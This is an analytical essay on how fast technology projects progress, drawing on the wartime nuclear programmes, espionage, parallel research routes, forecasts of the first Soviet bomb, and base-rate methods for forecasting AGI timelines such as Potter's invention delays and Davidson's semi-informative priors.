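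Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated Bothe's result with modern data in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They found that his graphite was too impure to be practical, though he had overstated its absorption by about a fifth. Many histories instead treat his result as a blunder that kept Germany from building a reactor. By February 1942 the German army knew about the impurity and judged that nobody could make carbon much purer. Germany was also desperately short of coke, which it needed to make both graphite and steel.

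The Americans nearly rejected graphite too. Their breakthrough came in the winter of 1941–42, when two physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that used unusually pure coke from a nearby oil refinery. The physicists then secured the highest production priority in the country, and an official telephoned one of them to say that his instructions were "to do what you tell me to do and shut up".

This account is more convincing than the story of a simple blunder, which owes much to Heisenberg's postwar recollections. Secrecy may still have made matters worse. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the impurity within months, but the army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. In New York, Leo Szilard suspected the same problem and kept pressing manufacturers about it. The Americans had better raw materials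 and higher priority, and they kept working on a problem the Germans had largely stopped investigating.

### How much time did spying save?

Soviet physicists made a different mistake by assuming that a reactor would contain an even mixture of uranium and moderator. In 1940 they correctly calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, but the mixture didn't have to be even. In March 1943 they learned from intelligence reports that the Americans and British were planning reactors that used natural uranium. They reconsidered and found a suitable layout almost at once. From reports that month they also learned that reactors would produce plutonium, and that plutonium could fuel a bomb.

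The Soviet Union began receiving atomic secrets in September 1941, when John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent a summary of the MAUD report. American scientists learned of the report's findings at about the same time. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme, moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and later supplied detailed information about the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typewritten pages. The first Soviet reactor, which started up in December 1946, was a copy of an American test reactor.

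Richard Rhodes, whose histories of the bomb are Ord's main source, favours the upper end of the usual estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. His main reason is that they learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than after Hiroshima. But they could not have used all of that 29-month head start, because in 1943 their programme had only about 20 scientists, 30 support staff and a couple of tonnes of uranium. Its director, Igor Kurchatov, said that uranium seized in Germany in 1945 brought forward the first reactor by about a year. That one shipment may therefore have saved almost as much time as years of espionage.

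By Hymans's count, the Soviet Union took four years from its decision to its first test. Adding back the one or two years it saved would bring its time close to the six years that Britain and France took. The comparison is rough because some of the saving came before the 1945 decision.

### Trying several routes at once

A programme can protect itself against mistakes like these by pursuing several technical approaches to the same goal. In May 1942 the Americans had five ways of obtaining material for a bomb: three for enriching uranium and two for making plutonium. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) quotes an official historian who called them "five horses running neck and neck". The government backed all five, at an expected cost of about $100 million each.

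Suppose there are n independent approaches, each with a chance q of meeting the deadline. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.4, a single approach will probably fail, but five together have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Each extra approach adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance by 24 percentage points and the fifth by only 5.

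Sponsors pay for several routes because they can't tell in advance which will work. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the expected ranking of the five American routes changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant less than a year later. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work, and they became the most efficient way to enrich uranium. Ord thinks the wartime teams could have made them work if they had not settled on a basic design too early.

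Penicillin had a similar history. The US government backed both growing the drug from mould and synthesising it. The officials in charge expected synthesis to be easier and cheaper, but it failed during the war, while monthly output of natural penicillin rose about 1,500-fold between December 1943 and June 1945. Backing both routes also reportedly made some drug companies hesitate to build plants for natural penicillin, because a synthetic version might make those plants worthless.

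### When the routes fail together

The figure of 92 per cent assumes that the five approaches are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of success is 40 per cent, the same as for one approach.

Most real cases lie in between. For example, there might be a 50 per cent chance that a hidden obstacle blocks every route, and each route might have an 80 per cent chance of success if there is no such obstacle. Each route still has a 40 per cent chance overall, as before. But the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is now only about 50 per cent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above that.

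Shared errors can be hard to see. Park and colleagues found that the American and German graphite teams, working in secret on opposite sides of the war, relied on the same inaccurate measurement, published in 1935. The many designs for fusion power stations have also shared the difficulty of controlling extremely hot fuel. A sponsor who counts the routes being tried without checking what they have in common will be overconfident.

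Small risks also add up across steps, as they do in the planning fallacy. A project that needs three separate steps, each with a 92 per cent chance of success, has about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding overall.

### What does it cost to save a month?

Parallel projects can be worthwhile even though most of them will turn out to have been unnecessary. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that they are most worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

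Nelson later illustrated the point with an imaginary fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer re-examines. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then shows whether the design is good or poor:

- A good design, which has a 40 per cent chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months.
- A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months.

The air force can build several different prototypes at the same time and develop a good one if there is one. The expected results, worked out from these figures, are as follows:

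| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected total cost | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

A second prototype saves both time and money, because it makes an expensive struggle with a poor design less likely. After that, each month saved costs about $650,000 with a third prototype, $2.2 million with a fourth and nearly $5 million with a fifth. If the air force thinks a month is worth $1 million, it should build three.

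Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out. The air force could build one prototype, test it, and build another only if the first was poor. Building up to three prototypes in sequence is expected to cost $80.4 million and take 65.7 months. Building all three at once would cost about $10 million more but save about 19 months.

This is an example of a time-cost trade-off. In 1962, Scherer and the economist Merton Peck described three main ways to shorten a project. A sponsor can assign more people to a task, start one stage before the previous one has finished, or pursue several approaches in parallel. Each costs more the further the sponsor takes it. It makes sense to stop speeding up the project when saving another month would cost more than having the result a month earlier is worth.

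General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He was partly right, because a slow project has to pay for its staff and buildings for longer. In Nelson's example, moving from one prototype to two also saves both time and money. But speeding up eventually stops saving money, and a crash programme generally goes well beyond that point.

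The Manhattan Project did not meet Nelson's third condition, since its competing routes were very expensive, and its justification was urgency. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat (2021) argue that in a crisis spending too much on research usually does less harm than spending too little, so governments should accept some duplication. This reasoning is sound if the danger is real. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the early American effort, yet Germany had scaled back its programme by mid-1942. Ord is surprised that the Allies did so little to spy on it until late in the war. Better intelligence would have cost far less than another factory, and might have changed how much the Allies valued speed.

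### Work that more money cannot speed up

In Nelson's example, the aircraft takes at least 40 months however many prototypes the air force builds, because the steps are serial. The 20 months of further development cannot begin until someone has spent 20 months on a prototype.

A formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law shows how much serial steps matter. Let s be the share of the original schedule that extra resources cannot shorten, and let k be the factor by which resources increase. Then

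greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If four years of work in a ten-year project cannot be split up, s is 0.4. Ten times the resources would cut the other six years to 0.6 years at best, so the project would take 4.6 years and be about 2.2 times as fast. Even unlimited resources could not make it more than 2.5 times as fast, because the four years would remain.

Real projects usually speed up less than the formula allows, because it assumes that ten times as many people finish the divisible work in a tenth of the time, with no time lost to training or coordination.

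The Trinity test came 34 months after Groves took charge and nearly ten months after the first Hanford reactor started. If nothing could have shortened those last ten months, the project could have gone at most about three and a half times as fast, even if all the earlier work had been instant. The true limit is uncertain, because more reactors might have produced enough plutonium sooner.

Managers can sometimes avoid a serial step by overlapping stages, as the Americans did when they began full-sized factories without waiting for pilot plants. This saves time if the early guesses are right, but wrong guesses lead to expensive mistakes, or to a factory with nothing ready to make, as the German army risked when it began building a V-2 factory before the rocket had flown. A new idea can also remove a serial step altogether, which the formula does not allow for because it treats s as fixed.

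### Scarce experts and unwritten know-how

For some kinds of work, a sponsor cannot increase resources tenfold, however much it spends. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, the US wartime research agency had already engaged 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists, according to figures that Gross and Sampat cite. At least two members of the committee that paid for the early fission research questioned whether so many of the best physicists should be working on uranium.

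Adding experts also takes time because much of what they know is not written down, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. A cook, for example, may be able to tell by feel that dough is ready but not explain exactly how. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from historical records and designers' recollections that such knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. They suggest that if everyone who had it retired without training successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

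An article in The Independent gives the example of the physicist Edward Teller, who recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

In the Nth Country Experiment, a few young physicists produced a credible bomb design from public information, which seems to be evidence against the importance of unwritten skills. But they never had to build the bomb, and unwritten skills probably matter most in the workshop and the factory. Designers' recollections may still exaggerate the importance of these skills, since designers have some reason to think of their own as irreplaceable. The Soviet case fits a moderate version of the argument that unwritten skills matter. Thousands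 of pages of stolen documents saved a year or two, but Soviet engineers still needed four years to build a bomb once the decision was made.

### Knowing that it can be done

The most valuable secret may have been that a bomb was feasible. Ord describes this fact as "a single bit of information", the answer to a yes-or-no question. Before 1945 governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or whether they could afford one at all. A government that spent too little would get nothing for its money.

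Knowing that a weapon is feasible can change whether a government should develop it. Suppose a weapon would cost $2 billion to develop and a government values it at $10 billion. If its advisers see only a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit is $1 billion and the government should not start the project. Once another country has tested such a weapon, the chance might rise to 80 per cent and the expected benefit to $8 billion, so the project would clearly be worth starting even though the physics and the cost are the same.

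The Soviet Union behaved similarly, increasing its effort after learning in 1942 that other countries were working on a bomb, and far more sharply after Hiroshima. Stalin had known about the American project for years, but Windows on Theory notes that seeing the bomb used had a profound effect on him. The Americans had unintentionally given away part of the secret in 1940, when Soviet scientists noticed that leading American physicists had disappeared from the journals and guessed why.

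A successful test also helps later programmes choose between routes. The Americans paid for five ways to obtain bomb material partly because they did not know which would work. A country that knows which ones worked can concentrate on one or two and spend much less.

Proof that a technology is possible is less useful to a programme that cannot do the work needed to build it. Iraq and Libya began their atomic bomb projects decades after Hiroshima, when everyone knew a bomb was possible, but neither built one.

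## Did experts at the time foresee how fast the work would go?

Experts misjudged the pace of nuclear work in both directions. Until the discovery of fission, many leading physicists doubted that anyone would ever get useful power from atoms. Once a bomb looked feasible, its supporters expected it to cost much less and take somewhat less time than it did. After the war, American officials overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build its own. Forecasters have made similar mistakes about AI, most clearly by underestimating its recent progress in mathematics.

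### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of September 1933 is a standard example of an expert failing to foresee a development, but accounts of what he dismissed differ. In the version in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he meant only that nobody could use atomic energy with the methods and knowledge of the day. A biography cited in the notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) has him adding that physicists were "not likely ever to be able to do so". In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported, without either qualification, that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine.

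Rutherford's narrower statement, about machines that fired protons at atoms, was correct. A one-million-volt proton released about 17 times its own energy when it split a lithium nucleus, but only about one proton in 100 million split one. The machine therefore used roughly six million times as much energy as it released. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, compares getting energy this way to making antimatter in a particle accelerator to fuel an engine.

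Rutherford was also less certain than the famous quotation suggests. Around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's security. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy.

The speech prompted Szilard to think of a neutron chain reaction, but he did not foresee fission either. He first suspected beryllium, partly because of an error in published data, and the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such "fantastic ideas" in England. In the last days of 1938, after another candidate had failed, Szilard asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the chain reaction. Hahn had discovered fission that month. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a cable to London asking that his request be disregarded.

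Other experts disagreed with one another throughout these years. Badash and colleagues found that the chemists Frederick Soddy and Francis Aston confidently predicted atomic power, while Robert Millikan and Albert Einstein dismissed it. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come eventually, but only after people had travelled to the Moon. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, said in 1936 that the more physicists learned, the more remote the goal seemed. The optimists were right that atomic power would come, but they hoped to get it by improving processes that never became useful. Nobody predicted that a nucleus would break into two large pieces and release enough neutrons to split others.

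Expert opinion changed quickly once physicists had measurements. When Szilard proposed keeping fission research secret, around 1 February 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, with a chance of 10 per cent. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website of a book about the dangers of AI, retells the story as a lesson in taking such odds seriously. By March, experiments had shown that fission released extra neutrons, and Fermi agreed to delay publishing his results. His estimate may not have been a bad forecast, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

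Bohr's doubts were about the industrial effort a bomb would need. In April 1939 he argued that uranium-235 was so hard to separate that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". In the better-known version that Ord quotes, the United States would have to become "one huge factory". When Bohr saw the Manhattan Project, he joked that he had been right, but the project never took more than a small share of the US economy. He was right about the physics, however. Later in April 1939 he told American physicists that enough pure uranium-235 could in theory devastate the area for miles around.

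### How much uranium, and at what cost?

The cost of a uranium bomb depended on how much uranium-235 it needed and how much each kilogram cost to separate. Estimating the cost meant multiplying these two numbers, so if each might be wrong by a factor of ten, the result might be wrong by a factor of 100.

Estimates of the amount changed enormously in two years:

| Date | Source | Uranium needed |
|---|---|---|
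| May 1939 | Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris | 13 to 44 tons, depending on the arrangement |
| February 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain | "a pound or two" |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD committee | 10 kg |
| August 1945 | The Hiroshima bomb | 64 kg, though less would have worked |

Perrin's estimate of the critical mass was hundreds of times too high, Frisch and Peierls's first estimate was dozens of times too low, and the MAUD committee's was the right order of magnitude. Ord treats Perrin's estimate as one for uranium-235, but other accounts say it was for ordinary uranium. If those accounts are right, much of the drop in the estimates from tons to pounds came from considering a different material, and Perrin's arithmetic may have been better than it looks.

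The low estimate of 1940 was wrong, but it led the British government to set up the MAUD committee when officials were close to dropping uranium research. The committee then corrected much of the error.

The committee's cost estimates were far worse. It expected a plant that could make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. It put the operating cost at $1.4 million per bomb. Ord calculates that the true figure was about 70 times higher, partly because each bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 as the committee expected. Per kilogram of uranium-235, the operating cost was about 13 times the estimate.

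The committee was also too optimistic about time. It expected the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, about two and a half years after its report, but the Americans took four years. This was an example of the planning fallacy. The committee's members were among the best-informed people in the world and had solved the physics, but they had never built the factories. The low cost estimate may have helped the project survive. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had predicted the final bill of $2 billion.

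### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

Forecasting was easier for Americans after August 1945, because they knew that a bomb was possible and how to build one, and only one rival, the Soviet Union, seemed likely to try soon. Even so, estimates of how long it would take ranged from two years to 20 years to never, according to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?* According to War on the Rocks, President Truman was among those who thought "never". American intelligence generally expected a Soviet bomb in 1952 or later, according to OSTI's *Nuclear Proliferation (1949-Present)*, an official US history, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

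| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | About 1951 | 2 years late |
| November 1945 | Leslie Groves | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 1947 | 2 years early |
| 1946 | The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | About 1951 | 2 years late |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 years late |
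| 1948 | The physicist Arthur Compton | 1952 at the earliest | At least 2 years late |
| July 1948 | CIA analysts | Most probably mid-1953 | Almost 4 years late |

Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone, but his forecast was the least accurate in the table. He thought that Soviet industry, devastated by the war, could not support such a project, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. He also knew the secret, unknown to most other forecasters, that the United States and Britain controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. In October 1945 he told Congress that another powerful country would need five to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried. The 15 to 20 years he gave in November was for a project carried out in complete secrecy.

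Szilard, Bethe and Seitz reasoned mainly from the science. Many American physicists had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them just as capable. Bethe and Seitz also considered industry, motives and access to uranium, and concluded that a determined country would need about five years to build an atomic bomb.

Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, since uranium shortages and ruined industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves failed to allow for Stalin's ability to force a poor country to put a bomb ahead of its people's needs, and he seems to have ignored Soviet spying. The physicists Szilard, Bethe and Seitz did not allow for spying either. It probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the first Soviet bomb would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, very close to what the three physicists had predicted.

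The CIA's forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate as analysts studied the question. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how a range of 1950 to 1953 narrowed towards 1953. The analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. In 1947 they received good evidence that a German factory was sending the Soviet Union materials for uranium production on a huge scale. They set it aside because the surveys implied that there was not enough ore, although mines in the Urals were already supplying some.

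One of the analysts' calculations came close to the date of the first Soviet test, August 1949. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just started a small reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to reach the Trinity test, so the analysts took January 1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and adding 31 months to that gives July 1949, a month before the test. The starting date was therefore a larger source of error than the use of American experience, which Steury argues was a poor guide to the Soviet programme. The close match may be partly luck, though it helped that Soviet engineers were copying American designs.

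By July 1948 the CIA regarded mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for the first Soviet bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The agency repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The National Security Archive reports that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later told Congress the forecast was off by only a "few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date, but the date the CIA had called most probable was almost four years too late.

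Many people predicted five years, but Gordin warns against being reassured by this agreement. Some meant five years to a first test, while others may have meant five years to a working reactor or a stockpile. Some also kept saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the date they predicted became later each time.

Some estimates of the time a bomb would take were too short. India is usually said to have claimed in 1966 that it could build one within 18 months, but it did not test a device until May 1974. Governments have reasons to exaggerate in this way. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, the Soviet foreign minister hinted that his country already knew the secret of the bomb, and the hint may have helped to deter an American attack. Cockcroft had no such motive when he wrongly forecast fusion power in 1958. Some forecasts were correct, such as the United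 States' announcement of China's 1964 test a few weeks before it happened.

### The record of AI forecasts

Early AI researchers mostly expected faster progress than they got. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would surpass human intelligence in about 1978, and by 1970 had moved the date to about 1994. Muehlhauser also describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27 per cent of those who answered expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32 per cent within 50. The other 42 per cent correctly expected it to take longer, as no such machine existed by 2022.

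People often exaggerate these early mistakes. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

More recent forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics have instead been too low. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid experienced forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The best model then solved about 7 per cent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025, but a model reached 50.3 per cent by June 2022, three years earlier than they expected. But in the same contest they overestimated how quickly image-recognition systems would learn to resist deliberately misleading pictures.

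In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Specialists put it at 8.6 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on other subjects, put it at 2.3 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-standard scores in July 2025. A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

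These two mathematical questions are closely related, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. But they have an advantage over most historical anecdotes, because the forecasters answered precise questions before anyone knew the results.

Forecasts of general ability are harder to score because the predicted dates have not yet arrived. A 2022 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines to outperform people at every task, and the similar 2023 survey gave 2047. A shift of 13 years in one year suggests that at least one of the estimates was poor.

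The answers also depend on the wording. In an earlier survey, researchers estimated 44 years when the question was about machines doing every task, but 121 years when it was about machines replacing people in every occupation. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) takes this gap as a sign that the respondents had no real basis for their numbers. A reader replied that those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several easier jobs, and may have kept choosing later dates to be consistent. Either explanation is a reason to put little weight on the exact year.

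### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that people should not wait for a clear sign before preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across almost all intellectual work. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he expects nothing to make preparing for AGI acceptable in the same way.

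He offers several reasons why experts will not raise the alarm. Researchers judge the difficulty of a task by their present tools, although better tools may soon make it easy. Progress depends on the people who know most, and others may not know what those people have learned. Above all, an expert who cannot yet see how to do something feels much the same whether success is two years away or 50. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew in 1903.

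Yudkowsky's other main example is weaker. He writes that Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before Fermi achieved one. The figure appears to come from Fermi's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that one was possible, and Fermi changed his mind within about two months. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power was 50 years away, but admits that he has lost the source.

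One objection is that Yudkowsky selected his anecdotes. People remember an expert who said "50 years" just before a breakthrough and forget the many who said it and were right. In MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of his essay, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky accepts that many forecasts of a distant breakthrough were correct, but he argues that they sound the same whether they are right or wrong, so we can learn little from them.

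Whether that is true depends on two frequencies, as a standard rule of probability shows:

new odds that AGI is near = old odds × (how often experts say "decades" when it is near ÷ how often they say it when it is far)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI is near, then hears experts say it is decades away. If experts say this 90 per cent of the time when AGI is far off and 80 per cent of the time when it is near, the chance falls only to 18 per cent. If they instead say it only 20 per cent of the time when AGI is near, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Wright's mistake shows that experts sometimes say "decades" when success is near, but we cannot estimate how often they do so from a few chosen cases.

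Even good forecasters will look foolish just before some breakthroughs. One of Yudkowsky's readers gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the last, the correct expectation is that it will take 20 more, but there is a 23 per cent chance of success within the next five. Similarly, an expert can reasonably expect AGI to take decades and still think there is a serious chance of it arriving within a few years, because the expected time is an average, not a minimum.

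The essay also describes a conference at which Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one predicted that no system would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The prediction seems to have held for the two years, but a system reached 90 per cent later in 2019. So an expert could correctly predict that AI would not do something by a certain date and still have very little warning of when it would.

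The claim that no milestone will settle whether AGI is close has held up better than the anecdotes about Wright and Fermi. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, suggests that a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow, but they never did. AI had already passed earlier tests, such as winning at chess and Go, without most people concluding that AGI was close.

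## What do large samples of inventions add to a few famous cases?

The evidence so far comes from 17 nuclear weapons projects, six other military programmes and a few famous disappointments. These samples are small, and people remember most of the cases because they were dramatic, so they may be poor guides to how technology usually develops. Researchers have looked for a wider base rate in several ways. Brian Potter asked how long inventions take to appear once they are possible. Tom Davidson asked how often ambitious fields of research reach their goals, and the research group AI Impacts asked how often a technology leaps far ahead of its past trend.

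### How long do inventions wait?

Potter, who writes about the history of technology, used Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2026 to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a blog post about the results, gives the aeroplane as an example. Powered flight needed an engine that was light for its power, and such engines appeared in about 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date. The Wright brothers flew roughly 15 years later, in 1903.

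Most of the inventions could not have come much earlier than they did. Of the 60 made after 1900, 75 per cent appeared within ten years of the date when several teams could have built them. The delays would be longer if measured from the earlier date when one exceptional inventor might have succeeded. A few inventions came much later than they could have, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

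Potter published the full prompt and Claude's output for every invention, so historians can check the reasoning case by case. The method may make inventors look quicker than they were. Claude had to rely on what people have written about each invention, and those writers knew when it was made. They may have assumed that whatever came just before the invention was the last thing it needed, which would put the date of possibility too close to the date of invention. Because the threshold is only ten years, small errors can move an invention from one group to the other. If powered flight became feasible in 1895 instead of the late 1880s, the aeroplane moves from the slow group to the fast one.

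The sample also leaves out everything that nobody has invented yet. Potter could not include, for example, a device that became possible in 1980 but will not appear until 2060, a delay of 80 years. This survivorship bias is worst for recent inventions, because only the quick ones have had time to appear. The sample is also fairly small. Even if its 60 inventions had been chosen at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 63 to 84 per cent.

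Brooks, a roboticist, gives a slower rule of thumb in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He thinks new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some take much longer because of false starts or one very hard step. The two figures are compatible because Brooks counts from the idea, while Potter counts from when everything needed is available. Szilard's chain reaction took nine years to get from idea to laboratory demonstration, in Fermi's reactor, but only four of those years came after the discovery of fission.

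Potter's figure can therefore help only someone who already has a view on when several teams will be able to build AGI to estimate when it will arrive. A person who sees a 40 per cent chance that several teams will be able to build it by 2030 could combine that with the 75 per cent from the history of inventions and infer at least a 30 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.75) of AGI by 2040.

### Learning from years of failure

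In his 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson makes a forecast without that knowledge. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth summer project, and has heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson adds to the usual definition of AGI that the software must cost no more than people doing the same work.

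In the simplest version, each year is a trial that may or may not produce AGI. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. The forecaster starts with a guess of 1/N for the first year and lowers it after each failure:

chance of success next year = 1/(N + n)

Here n is the number of years that have passed without success. The formula includes one "virtual success", an imaginary past success that represents the forecaster's initial beliefs. Someone who chooses an N of 300 reasons as if there had been 300 yearly trials before 1956 and one had succeeded. By 2020 another 64 years had passed without success, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 364.

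To cover a longer period, one multiplies together the chances of failing in each year. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a short formula for a period of m years:

chance of success within m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

For the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, this gives 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

The number of virtual successes controls how much the forecaster learns from failure. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100 and the next 100 years all fail, the annual chance falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, 1 in 110 with ten, and 1 in 1,100 with 0.1. Davidson prefers a number between 0.5 and 1, and for an N of 300 the choice within that range changes the forecast by less than a percentage point.

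The choice of N matters far more. Davidson generalises a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which in effect sets N at 2. That would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 91 per cent chance of building AGI within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. For 2020 to 2036, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI at 20 per cent, while an N of 1,000 puts it at 1.5 per cent.

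### Where does the 300 come from?

Davidson tried to narrow down N with four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
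| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the first class he lists 11 technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. In his model the chance of success reaches 50 per cent after N − 1 years, so a median of 75 years gives an N of 76. That would put the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 at about 10 per cent.

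But all 11 technologies succeeded, so the list has survivorship bias. Davidson allowed for this by assuming only a 25 per cent chance of success within the first 100 years, which gives an N of about 300. This adjustment cut the forecast by more than half, but it is a judgement, because he had no count of the equally ambitious fields that failed. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably choose numbers that differ from his by a factor of three or more.

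The third class is a check on the method. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and each has a high chance of success every year, the formula will predict far more successes per decade than anyone has seen. Davidson expected fewer than one such technology every 20 years, so he kept the first-year chance below 1 in 100.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore ran the calculation in two other ways. In one, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research in general, so trials happened about two and a half times as fast as in a typical field. This raised the central forecast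 from 4 to 8 per cent.

In the other, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so there would be many such trials by 2036. The central forecast rose to 15 per cent.

Davidson combined the three versions, gave less weight to those that had expected AGI by 2020, and reserved some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His final estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent. For 2100 it was 20 per cent, with a range from 5 to 35 per cent.

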